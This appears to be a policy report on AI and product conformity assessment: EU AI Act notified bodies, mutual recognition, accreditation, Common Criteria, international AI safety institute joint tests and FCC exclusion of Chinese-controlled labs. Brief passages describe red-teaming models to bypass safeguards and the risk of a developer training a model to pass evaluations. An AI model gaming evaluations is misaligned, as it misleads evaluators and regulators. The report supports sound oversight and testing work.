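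BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the German testing company DEKRA as the first body accredited to audit biometric systems under the Act. Accreditation alone does not allow DEKRA to issue the certificates. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its *Notification* procedure page that a body may issue them only after the Commission and the other member states have been officially notified of its designation.

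Bodies already notified under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, may temporarily assess the AI in products covered by that law before being designated under the AI Act. The authorities must already have checked the bodies' independence, competence and staffing, and the bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

The timing of this solution is odd, because the AI rules for products start to apply only in August 2028. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Omnibus, describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would expire about six months before most manufacturers need it. The article sets a deadline only for applying. The European Parliament and Council did not specify whether a body that has applied in time may continue while it waits for a decision. If it may not, the queue for assessments could be much longer than Team-NB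 fears.

### Assessors from outside the EU

According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, a body established under the law of a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

A foreign laboratory, however skilled its biometric testers, therefore cannot certify for the EU market until its government and the EU have signed an agreement. Recital 127 of the Act refers to the EU's commitments under world trade rules and supports recognising competent bodies wherever they are established. It also provides that the Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements, but it still makes an agreement a condition.

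The EU has long had such agreements with seven countries. Typically, each side lets approved laboratories in the other country check products against its own rules. An American laboratory, for example, tests radio equipment bound for Europe against European requirements.

| Partner | In force since | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1998 | Telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, medicines manufacturing and some other sectors |
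| Australia | 1999 | Medical devices, machinery, electrical and telecommunications equipment, vehicles, medicines manufacturing |
| New Zealand | 1999 | Much the same as Australia, without vehicles |
| Japan | 2002 | Telecommunications and electrical equipment, chemical laboratories, medicines manufacturing |
| Switzerland | 2002 | 20 product sectors, many of them based on equivalent laws |
| Israel | 2013 | Medicines manufacturing |
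| Canada | 2017 (provisionally, replacing a 1998 agreement) | Electrical and radio equipment, toys, machinery, construction products and others |

None of the EU's mutual recognition agreements covers the AI Act. Each one lists the sectors it covers, and negotiators finished most of the agreements long before anyone proposed a law on AI. Adding a sector takes a further agreement, and recognition may not work in practice even for a listed sector. For example, the medical devices annex to the agreement with the United States never became fully operational.

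The rule is less clear for AI inside a product that an agreement does cover. The Canadian agreement includes toys, and a talking toy might contain a high-risk AI system. A Canadian body could be entitled to certify the toy's physical safety but not its AI. Under the safer reading of Article 39, the AI needs a separate agreement, and the manufacturer would have to pay a second assessor in Europe.

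Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market beyond the EU. Once the AI Act has become part of the EEA Agreement, their laboratories can become notified bodies in much the same way as those in member states.

### Three laboratories and one biometric system

Suppose a company wants to sell EU football clubs a system it has developed to recognise banned supporters at stadium gates. Because this is a remote biometric identification system and no complete set of harmonised standards exists, the company needs a notified body. An American, a Swiss and a Chinese laboratory all offer to certify the system. Each has tested hundreds of similar systems and has no ties to the company.

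The Chinese, American and Swiss laboratories cannot assess AI systems under the Act, however well they do the work. The EU has no mutual recognition agreement on product assessments with China. It has agreements with the United States and Switzerland, but neither covers AI systems, even though the Swiss agreement is much broader than the American one.

The Swiss agreement has a joint committee that can add and update chapters. But Switzerland decided in February 2025 not to copy the AI Act, and chapters based on equivalent laws would be hard to extend to AI without an equivalent Swiss law. The American agreement would need a new annex, and the two governments would have to trust each other's way of approving AI assessors, which the United States does not yet have. China and the EU would need an entirely new agreement.

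Each laboratory could instead take the common route of setting up a company in a member state and applying there. BSI, the British certifier, lost its status as a notified body in the United Kingdom after Brexit and now certifies medical devices for the EU through a Dutch company. The Swiss testing group SGS has notified bodies in Belgium and Finland. Each laboratory's new company would need its own staff and insurance.

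The three subsidiaries would face the same requirements under Article 31. A notifying authority worried about the Chinese parent could ask whether the subsidiary could keep information confidential, or whether the parent had a stake in a competing maker of biometric systems. The Commission and other member states could raise the same points during the objection period. But if the answers were satisfactory, the Act would give no ground for refusing the application simply because the owner is Chinese or is a state.

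A laboratory might also offer to run tests for a notified body as a subcontractor. The notified body would remain fully responsible, and the provider would have to agree. Subcontractors must meet the requirements of Article 31 of the Act, one of which is establishment in a member state. Read literally, this requirement rules out a laboratory in Boston, Zurich or Shenzhen. A notified body that depended on foreign testers would want to clarify this with its notifying authority first.

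The EU's rule is strict about where an assessor is incorporated but not about who owns it. This suits a system built on supervision, because a notifying authority can inspect a company on its own territory, demand its files and withdraw its designation, and injured people can sue it in a European court. The rule does less to address the concern that a foreign government might pressure the parent company.

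### How Switzerland lost recognition

Mutual recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to the assessors' quality. Until 2021, Swiss bodies could certify medical devices for the EU market, and Swiss manufacturers could sell there almost as if they were in the EU. The mutual recognition agreement referred to the old medical devices directive, so the two sides needed to update its medical devices chapter when a stricter regulation replaced the directive on 26 May 2021.

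The EU declined because it did not want to update individual agreements without a general treaty on Swiss access to the single market. The two sides had been negotiating that treaty for years, but the talks had stalled over wage protection, state aid and the rights of EU citizens living in Switzerland. The Swiss government broke off the talks on the day the new regulation took effect. The Commission announced the same day that it no longer regarded certificates from Swiss bodies as valid.

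Swiss manufacturers could keep selling in the EU, but as third-country companies they had to use a notified body in the EU, appoint a representative there, work through importers and change their labels. The trade association Swiss Medtech put the initial cost to the industry at 114 million Swiss francs, about 2 per cent of its exports to the EU, and the continuing cost at 75 million francs a year, about 1.4 per cent. The association was campaigning for a new agreement, so it had no reason to underestimate these costs. Most of the expense came from representatives and paperwork rather than from replacing Swiss certifiers.

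Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates because its hospitals depended on imported devices. The loss of recognition also led its parliament to tell the government in 2022 to open the market to devices approved under non-European systems, such as the American one.

In December 2024 the EU and Switzerland finished negotiating a new package of agreements. It would update the chapter on medical devices and limit how far either side could retaliate in one field over a dispute in another. The package still needs Swiss approval, and voters are expected to make the final decision in 2027 at the earliest. Until it takes effect, Swiss assessments of medical devices remain unrecognised in the EU.

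An agreement on AI would face the same pressure, probably more often. Recognition of Swiss certificates lapsed because a new law replaced the one named in the agreement. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, and will surely amend it again. If each important change required an update to the agreement, either government could withhold recognition each time until it got something else it wanted.

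### The separate route for general-purpose models

Notified bodies do not check general-purpose models as such. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The most demanding duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

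Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and providers that refuse face fines.

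This power makes the Commission less dependent on a developer's goodwill than METR was at OpenAI. The law would back a Commission evaluator's request for access, and the developer would not have chosen the evaluator and could not end the relationship after a bad report.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Nationality is not a criterion, so the Commission could appoint a university team in Singapore or METR, which already advises the AI Office. Before appointing METR, it would have to decide whether METR's ties to developers were compatible with independence.

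The scientific panel has a nationality rule. The Act requires fair geographical representation, and the Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 limits the panel to 60 members and reserves most places for nationals of EU and EEA countries. The rule affects who advises the AI Office and who can trigger an investigation. It does not restrict the choice of evaluators, so an American researcher who missed a seat because of the quota could still test a model for the Commission.

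Developers are more likely to deal day to day with evaluators they have chosen themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they meet the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents it as comparable to harmonised standards, although only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

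The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to test a model for systemic risks themselves and to have independent outside evaluators test it too. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, suitable information security and a commitment to protect confidential business information. A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. After release, it must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including ones with fewer safeguards.

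The code does not restrict where evaluators come from or who owns them. A Chinese laboratory that could not certify a football club's camera system could therefore, in principle, test a frontier model for a developer that had signed the code. But the developer would have to be satisfied with the laboratory's security, which would rule it out for most American companies.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because few evaluators can test frontier models, the second exception could apply fairly often, and the company that benefits from it also judges who counts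 as qualified.

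## International recognition of accreditation and security evaluations

The EU's AI Act lets a foreign laboratory work as a notified body only if its government has an agreement with the EU. Accreditation bodies recognise each other on much easier terms. Their worldwide arrangement includes bodies from the United States, China and Ukraine. Hong Kong still listed Russia's accreditation body as a partner three years after the invasion of Ukraine. But the arrangement does not bind governments. In IT security, governments agreed to accept one another's certificates but later narrowed the agreement. For AI models, governments have mainly run joint tests.

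### How accreditation bodies recognise each other

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certifiers. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced both on 1 January 2026 and combined the two arrangements. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from Global ACI's chair to regulators, explains that existing results keep their recognition and that the old ILAC and IAF marks will probably remain valid until 2029.

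An accreditation body becomes a signatory by passing a peer evaluation. Staff from other accreditation bodies examine its work and watch some of its assessments, and a council of signatories then decides whether to admit it. Regional groups do much of this work. One of them, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), had 44 signatories in June 2026, including bodies in Algeria, Egypt, Israel and Türkiye. EA scheduled 21 evaluations for 2026, mostly to renew a body's status or extend it to new kinds of work (EA, 2026). Global ACI evaluates the regional groups, and EA's re-evaluation was due in the second half of 2026.

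Recognition covers only the activities that the evaluators have examined, so a body might be a signatory for testing laboratories but not for certifiers of management systems. If a regional group suspends a signatory, the signatory can also lose its worldwide status. ILAC's *Signatory status of AERSSC, Nepal suspended* (2023) describes how this happened to a Nepalese body after the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) suspended it.

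Signatories must supply the evaluators for peer evaluation, so evaluators work for organisations that will later be evaluated themselves. This is a weakness, because a harsh evaluator might expect harsh treatment in return. But every signatory also vouches for the others' work, which gives it some reason to keep out bodies that do poor work. According to EA's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), about 90 per cent of evaluation reports raised no critical issues, so members could decide those cases by online vote. The figure alone doesn't show whether most bodies are well run or evaluators are lenient.

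### What signing commits a member to

EA's signatories accept that their accreditation systems are equivalent and that results from the laboratories and certifiers they accredit are reliable. According to the *FAQ / Information* page of HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation service, its partners treat a report carrying HKAS's endorsement as technically equal to one carrying their own. The wording that members sign in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* sheet is fairly soft, since they agree to follow the terms "to the best of our ability".

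The signatories are accreditation bodies, and their agreement does not bind the ministries that decide what may be sold. DAkkS (2026), Germany's accreditation body, explains that a product's conformity is recognized only if a state refers to the arrangement in its law or the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract. Global ACI therefore offers regulators and buyers a model clause that requires certificates from bodies accredited by any signatory. A health ministry that put this clause in a tender would agree to accept accredited certifiers from dozens of countries, including some it might regard as rivals.

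Governments often don't go that far. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts a carbon price on imports such as steel and cement, based on emissions checked by an accredited verifier. EA reports that a verifier outside the EU must get its accreditation from an accreditation body in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, so a Chinese verifier accredited by a Chinese signatory would still have to apply to a European body. The EU accepts foreign verifiers here but requires a European body to supervise them.

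European accreditation bodies were also wary of giving the new global organisation authority over them. ILAC and IAF had originally planned to merge. DAkkS's *German Accreditation Advisory Board* (2025) notice says that the merger failed because of objections from some members and problems with company and tax law, so the two founded a new organisation instead. In February 2025 the German board advised its government not to join for the time being.

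In September 2025 EA decided to apply to join Global ACI, but it wanted a guarantee that no member would have to follow rules that conflict with national or regional law (EA, 2025). DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* adds that EA would consider withdrawing if it did not get the changes it wanted. By May 2026 the draft constitution gave national law precedence (EA, *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly*, 2026). DAkkS had said that Germany could decide on joining only once EA's demands had been fully met. Global ACI (2026) announced in September that DAkkS had joined, so Global ACI has presumably met those demands.

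### Russia and Belarus after February 2022

The invasion of Ukraine tested whether recognition of an assessor's competence could continue during a war. EA (2022) condemned the invasion on 7 March and supported EU measures against Russia. Eight days later, IAF (2022) instead called neutrality fundamental to its work, especially when members come from countries in conflict.

Not all IAF members stayed neutral. The American accreditation body ANAB told the certifiers and laboratories it accredits to stop all ANAB-accredited activity in Russia and Belarus from 18 March. ANAB (2022) also required them to remove its name and symbols from anything associated with Russian or Belarusian organisations, sites or products. The order applied whether or not a client was under sanctions.

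Sanctions law then limited IAF's neutrality. The European Commission's *Recommendation to the EA in the context of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), a letter of 2 May, reminded accreditation bodies and assessors established in the EU that they had to comply with EU sanctions. On 13 May, IAF's *Additional Statement Regarding the Situation in Ukraine* (2022) barred work with any organisation under national, international or US sanctions. IAF noted that it was incorporated in the United States. Members that broke the rule, or were under sanctions themselves, risked suspension or expulsion.

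The rule applied to particular organisations, not to Russia as a whole. IAF's *FAQ* (2023) confirmed that IAF had not stopped activity in any country, including Russia, and that accredited work could continue there as long as nobody violated sanctions.

Belarus lost more of its recognition than Russia did. EA ended the membership of the Belarusian accreditation body, BSCA, in May 2023 because it had "ceased to meet the requirements" in EA's articles of association. EA's annual report does not name the requirements or mention the war as a reason. BSCA's *International Cooperation* page dates the end of its IAF membership to about the same time, without giving a reason. BSCA still describes itself as a signatory of ILAC's arrangement for laboratories, medical testing and inspection.

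ILAC's old directory still lists Russia's Federal Service for Accreditation as a signatory for testing, calibration, inspection and proficiency testing. In April 2025, Hong Kong's list of inspection partners, HKAS's *Hong Kong Inspection Body Accreditation Scheme (HKIAS)* (2025), included the Russian and Belarusian bodies alongside those of the United States, Britain, China and Ukraine. These lists predate Global ACI's takeover and do not establish either body's standing under Global ACI, but they show that the war had not removed either country from the laboratory arrangement.

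In Hong Kong, a Russian laboratory's inspection report could therefore be technically equal to a British one while European companies had legal reasons to avoid the laboratory's clients. Technical judgements under the arrangement were kept separate from politics, but this did little to help a laboratory that had lost its customers.

### Two certificates for AI management systems

The same arrangement can link AI certificates from rival countries. The American developer Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its certifier was Schellman Compliance, an American firm accredited by ANAB. ANAB belonged to IAF's arrangement for certifiers of management systems, which is now part of Global ACI's. An overseas buyer who has never heard of Schellman can therefore check that other accreditation bodies have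 evaluated ANAB, which supervises Schellman.

If a Chinese developer gets its certificate from a certifier in Beijing, the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) would normally have accredited that certifier. Other accreditation bodies evaluate CNAS much as they evaluate ANAB. A Chinese company could instead use the Chinese branch of a European certifier, and a European body might have accredited that certifier, so the certificate holder's nationality is not enough to identify who supervised the audit.

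The Anthropic certificate and the hypothetical Chinese one would be formally equal if both accreditation bodies were signatories for this kind of work. Each body would need recognition for management-system certification, which shows that it can supervise certifiers in general, and recognition for the narrower scheme that covers the certificate's subject. APAC (2026) includes AI management systems in its overview of schemes, alongside older subjects such as energy management and bribery prevention. A careful buyer would still check that each certificate's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 and that each accreditation body has the relevant recognition.

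Fellow accreditation bodies would have to treat the two certificates as equal, and so would a buyer whose contract contained Global ACI's model clause. A government regulator would have to do so only if its own law required it. Neither certificate would allow its certifier to assess a biometric system under Article 39 of the EU AI Act.

Sanctions could also prevent accredited certificates from being recognised equally. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, warned certifiers that US sanctions lists might apply to them if they used the logo of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) on certificates. Under IAF's 2022 rule, a Chinese developer on the main US sanctions list could have lost its accredited certificate even if its auditors had found nothing wrong. US export controls on a company did not automatically have this effect.

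### Common Criteria

Governments made a stronger promise to one another on the security of IT products. The Common Criteria are an international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a product certified in one member country should not need a second evaluation in another. The arrangement began in 1998 with a handful of Western countries and now has more than 30 members.

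The developer first writes a security target, which describes the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. It then hires a laboratory that the national scheme has approved. The laboratory examines the design, repeats some of the developer's tests and looks for vulnerabilities. The developer pays the laboratory, but the government's certification body, often part of a security agency, oversees the evaluation and reviews the work before issuing the certificate.

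Fewer than 20 members issue certificates. The rest only accept them, so a country can benefit from the arrangement without having its own laboratories. Britain, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts other members'. A country that wants to issue them must first let experts from existing members observe its scheme, and members check each other's schemes again every few years. This resembles the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies, except that the signatories are government agencies.

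An evaluation is done at one of seven assurance levels, which mainly indicate how deeply the laboratory has examined the product. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure product, because the laboratory examines only the functions and threats in the security target.

| Level | Typical depth of evaluation | Recognition under the 2014 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1–2 | Tests of the functions, a basic look at the design, a search for obvious vulnerabilities | Yes |
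| EAL3–4 | Closer study of the design and development process. At EAL4, also the source code or hardware design | Only under a shared specification for that type of product |
| EAL5–7 | Increasingly rigorous descriptions of the design, with mathematical methods at the top | No |

Before 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 for any type of product. In 2014 they limited general recognition to EAL2. They kept the higher limit only for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and test activities that governments, laboratories and companies write together for one type of product.

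The members' main reason was that evaluations had become hard to compare. Two laboratories could both award EAL4 after testing different functions by different methods, and governments disagreed about whether the extra paperwork at higher levels made products safer. A shared profile specifies what every laboratory should test and how, so the members gave up some depth in exchange for results that another laboratory could repeat.

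A member may also decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its law, especially when the product will protect classified information. The arrangement is not binding under national or international law, and its members have agreed not to enforce it in court. Even close allies therefore keep the right to do their own checks on systems that protect their classified information.

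China is not a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Its main evaluation centre, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, uses a Chinese version of the same standard, but other countries have not committed to accepting its certificates. Chinese companies can still have products certified in member countries, as Huawei has in Spain. Under the arrangement, other members should accept the Spanish findings, although American law bars federal agencies from buying much of Huawei's equipment. Recognition depends on where the evaluation took place and who supervised it, while other rules govern decisions about the manufacturer.

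Even within Europe, common rules alone do not produce uniform practice. The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, with accredited laboratories and certifiers. In April 2026, EA and the EU's cybersecurity agency held a workshop for accreditation bodies because several questions remained open, particularly how to accredit the laboratories. The bodies still needed to agree on how to apply a published standard, despite decades of experience with it.

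### Joint tests by government AI institutes

Governments have no arrangement for AI models like the one for the Common Criteria. The closest thing is a series of joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

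American, British and Singaporean teams led the first exercise in time for the network's opening meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for download, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucination", in which a model invents details that are not in the document it was given. Small differences in method affected the results. So did the techniques engineers use to make a large model cheaper to run, which meant that two institutes could both report testing the same model but have run versions that behaved slightly differently.

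Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The teams tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They tried to get the models to reveal private data, produce copyrighted material, help with violent and non-violent crimes, or ignore their safeguards. Another AI model and human speakers of each language graded the answers.

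The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader did not always agree with the humans. Different teams handled different languages, so a low score in one language could reflect weaker safeguards, an awkward translation or stricter human graders. To separate these causes, at least two teams would have to grade the same answers in the same language.

A third exercise, later in 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The teams used both downloadable and closed models, and focused more on the testing methods than on the scores. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because an agent's success depends on its tools, the number of attempts it gets and how long it is allowed to work.

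None of these exercises committed one government to accept another's findings. The network did not accredit the teams, set a pass mark or issue certificates. If Japan's institute found a model's safeguards adequate, Kenya could ignore the result or repeat the test. The institutes trusted each other enough to share methods, but that requires less trust than letting another country decide whether a model may be sold in their own.

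The joint tests most resemble proficiency testing, which laboratories use to check their own competence. An organiser sends the same sample, such as contaminated water, to many laboratories and compares their measurements, often with a value it already knows. A laboratory whose result is far off has to find out why. Accreditation bodies use these comparisons as evidence that a laboratory can do the work it wants to be accredited for.

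AI evaluators seldom have a known answer to check their results against. An organiser could partly supply one by training a model with a hidden flaw and asking each team to find it. This would show which teams can detect that kind of flaw, and would give governments a better reason to rely on a foreign team's report than shared membership of a network.

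## The US exclusion of Chinese-controlled test laboratories

A government may refuse a laboratory's test results because of who owns the laboratory, even if an accreditation body has found it competent. The United States has done this since September 2025 with laboratories that test phones, routers and other radio equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, calls the excluded laboratories "bad labs". By April 2026 it had reported 23 withdrawals and refusals of recognition. Its rules are the fullest recent example of an ownership test, which excludes an assessor because of who owns or controls it, regardless of the quality of its work.

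### How the United States approves radio equipment

Companies need FCC authorisation to sell most radio equipment in the United States. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) describes the main procedure. A test laboratory measures the device, checking for example whether it will interfere with other equipment and how much radiation reaches the user. A telecommunication certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to certify the device. The certification body sends the file to the FCC, which publishes most of it. The certification body also later retests samples of products it has certified.

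A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 and then recognition by the FCC. Accreditors reassess it at least every two years, but they do not consider national security. For some equipment, the supplier can use a simpler procedure, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which it declares that the product complies and may use a laboratory that the FCC has not recognised.

In May 2025 the FCC recognised 39 certification bodies, 23 of them in the United States and the rest in seven countries that had mutual recognition agreements with it. None was in China, but laboratories there tested about 75 per cent of certified devices. The FCC's follow-up order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), cites figures for 2024 from the testing company Sporton. American laboratories tested 3.6 per cent of devices that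 year, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5 per cent.

China has no such agreement with the United States, so its laboratories had to use one of three American accreditors, such as ANAB, rather than a Chinese one. Any laboratory in China that the FCC later removed had therefore satisfied an American accreditor first.

### Who the rule excludes

Since 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise equipment on its Covered List, which names products that the government considers an unacceptable security risk, including equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2024 it proposed to exclude laboratories in which a company on that list held at least 10 per cent. The rule it adopted in May 2025 goes much further. It bars any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs, wherever the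 body is located. Prohibited entities are:

- companies on the Covered List;
- organisations on six other lists from federal agencies or Congress, which cover export controls, Chinese military companies, forced labour in Xinjiang and Chinese chipmakers;
- "foreign adversaries", meaning the governments of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

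A direct or indirect holding of 10 per cent or more of a laboratory's shares or votes counts as ownership. An entity with a smaller holding, or none, can still trigger exclusion if it has the power to decide important matters, even if it has never used that power. The FCC's examples of such matters include the budget, the choice of senior managers, the dismissal of staff who handle sensitive technology and the policy on confidential information. A laboratory is also excluded if it belongs to a prohibited government, including a provincial or city government, or if a prohibited entity pays for most of its activities.

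The FCC defended the 10 per cent threshold by pointing to similar thresholds in banking, tax and telecommunications law. Most of these determine who must report or give notice of a holding, so they are weaker support for a rule that shuts a laboratory out of the market. A2LA, an American accreditor, told the FCC that it was unclear how a stake of 10 per cent or less affected national security. The FCC correctly replied that a minority owner can still exert control, but it did not show that owners with stakes this small usually do.

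The rules also require laboratories to certify that they have no prohibited owner, name everyone who holds 5 per cent or more, and report changes within 30 days. The FCC plans to publish the ownership information. But these requirements needed approval from the White House budget office, and the FCC still listed them as "delayed indefinitely" in its 2026 order. In the meantime, it has relied on its own investigations and on reviews of laboratories that apply for recognition or renewal.

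Before the FCC withdraws recognition, its engineering office sends the laboratory a letter describing the problem. The laboratory has 30 days to explain, correct the deficiency or show why it should keep its recognition. It could argue that the FCC has misidentified its owner, or that the owner has sold its shares. An excellent testing record would not help, because the rule makes no exception for one.

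### Enforcement

The rules took effect in early September 2025. On 8 September, the FCC (2025) announced proceedings against seven laboratories that it described as owned or controlled by the Chinese government. The recognition of four others had already expired. Two had not asked for renewal, and the FCC refused the other two. By the end of the month, the FCC had acted against 15 laboratories, and in February 2026 it withdrew recognition from six.

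The FCC's April 2026 total of 23 combines withdrawals, refusals and lapsed recognitions. The total is a little uncertain. The FCC's list names one company, KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing, twice, perhaps because it has two sites. The FCC also gives a total of 21 elsewhere in the same order. It seems to have added February's six to September's 15, although at least four of the six had already received notices in September.

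Either total is small compared with the roughly 600 laboratories that the FCC still recognised in early 2026, hundreds of them in countries without mutual recognition agreements. But the number of laboratories is a poor measure of how much testing had to move, because a large laboratory may handle far more devices than a small one.

### The nationality of a joint venture

TÜV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo) was one of the laboratories that lost recognition in February. TÜV Rheinland is the German company that certified the maker of the PIP breast implants. Its partner, the China Certification & Inspection Group (CCIC), is a Chinese state-owned company. The laboratory is in China, and its accreditation for FCC work had to come from an American body.

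The FCC classed the laboratory as owned or controlled by the Chinese government without stating how much of it either partner held. Under the rule, the exact split hardly matters once the Chinese state holds 10 per cent, even if a German owner holds the other 90. The FCC therefore never had to decide whether the laboratory was German or Chinese. An American partner did not protect UL-CCIC either. That laboratory, which shares its name with the American testing company UL, received a notice on the same day and is also among the 23.

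TÜV Rheinland could in principle buy out its partner and apply again. The same engineers could then test the same devices in the same building, and the FCC could accept their reports. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, would still object. It told the FCC that Chinese security laws can force companies to cooperate with the state, so no firm under Chinese jurisdiction can show it is independent, whoever owns it.

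If that is right, an ownership test misses much of the risk. In 2025 the FCC asked for comments on a wider ban covering every laboratory under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Bans “Bad Labs” Connected to Foreign Adversaries* (2025), the proposed wording included any entity physically or legally located in such a country. The wider ban would have excluded the laboratories that did about three-quarters of the testing. The FCC declined to adopt it in April 2026 but left the question open.

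### What the FCC proved and what it inferred

The FCC worries that a hostile owner could pressure a laboratory to overlook defects or falsify results, letting compromised devices into the American market. Laboratories also examine new products before they go on sale. The Justice Department's National Security Division warned that a foreign government could systematically collect information from these examinations and use it to find weaknesses.

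Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled 'Bad Labs'* reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr used Huawei as an example, doubting that anyone should trust a Huawei laboratory not to approve prohibited equipment. The FCC had already moved against a Huawei laboratory in April 2024. Exclusion is easiest to justify in this case, because a laboratory that belongs to a banned manufacturer has an obvious conflict of interest. But certification bodies, not test laboratories, approve equipment, so a Huawei laboratory would also have to deceive a certification body in the United States or a partner country.

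The Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association, a Chinese industry group, argued that the existing system had caused no national security incidents and that laboratories do not modify the products they test. The FCC responded that its rules were proactive, and gave no example of a laboratory that had faked a result or leaked a design. When the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade group, asked for specific evidence that anyone had abused the supplier's declaration, the FCC said it did not need any. It cited the TikTok decision, in which the Supreme Court gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about future threats.

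The 2026 order cites a few concrete cases, but none is evidence of misconduct by a laboratory testing equipment for the FCC. The FCC notes that Chinese phone makers quickly imitated the iPhone X, but the phone was already on sale by then, so they could have bought one. The FCC had also proposed the maximum fine for a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras over false statements in its application, but that company was a manufacturer, not a laboratory. Perhaps the most relevant case is that another regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, decided to stop accepting certain Chinese laboratories in January 2026. It complained of weak independent oversight in China, but its decision concerned different products.

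The lack of a proven case weakens the argument about false results more than the argument about leaks. Another laboratory can expose a false measurement by repeating the test, and certification bodies already retest some products. But a retest would not reveal that an employee had copied a design, so a regulator that waited for proof of copying might wait a very long time.

But the argument about leaks only partly supports the rule. A privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen sees the same confidential designs as a state-owned one, yet the rule does not exclude it unless one of its owners is a prohibited entity. Many of the devices are also made in China, where local factories already have the designs, so excluding a state-owned laboratory protects these devices less than it protects those designed and built elsewhere.

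### From ownership to reciprocity

In April 2026 the FCC also began to treat laboratories differently by location. For new technologies without settled test methods, certification bodies must consult FCC staff before they approve a device, which typically takes two to six weeks. The FCC decided to create a faster queue for devices tested in "Trusted Test Labs", and to shorten the list of technologies for which those devices need a consultation. A laboratory qualifies if it is in the United States or in an economy that has agreed, through a mutual recognition or trade agreement, to treat American laboratories on equal terms, and the FCC does not have to find that its measurements are better than other laboratories'.

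The order also requires laboratories and certification bodies to disclose how many people do FCC work and where they work. A2LA supported this because a laboratory's employees may do some tasks remotely from a foreign adversary country. The FCC wants business addresses, not home addresses. It will set up a confidential channel for reporting violations. It will also give certification bodies a single list of prohibited entities, because several had complained about having to search many lists. According to the FCC, most of the order took effect on 15 June 2026, but the delayed requirement to report ownership did not.

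The FCC's more drastic proposal is to stop recognising any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body in a country without a reciprocal agreement. FCC (2026), a press release of 30 April, gives a two-year phase-out after a final rule. The FCC also asked whether to charge a fee, perhaps $20,000, for devices tested in such countries in the meantime. Its notice in the Federal Register set deadlines of 15 June for comments and 14 July for replies. The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule since then.

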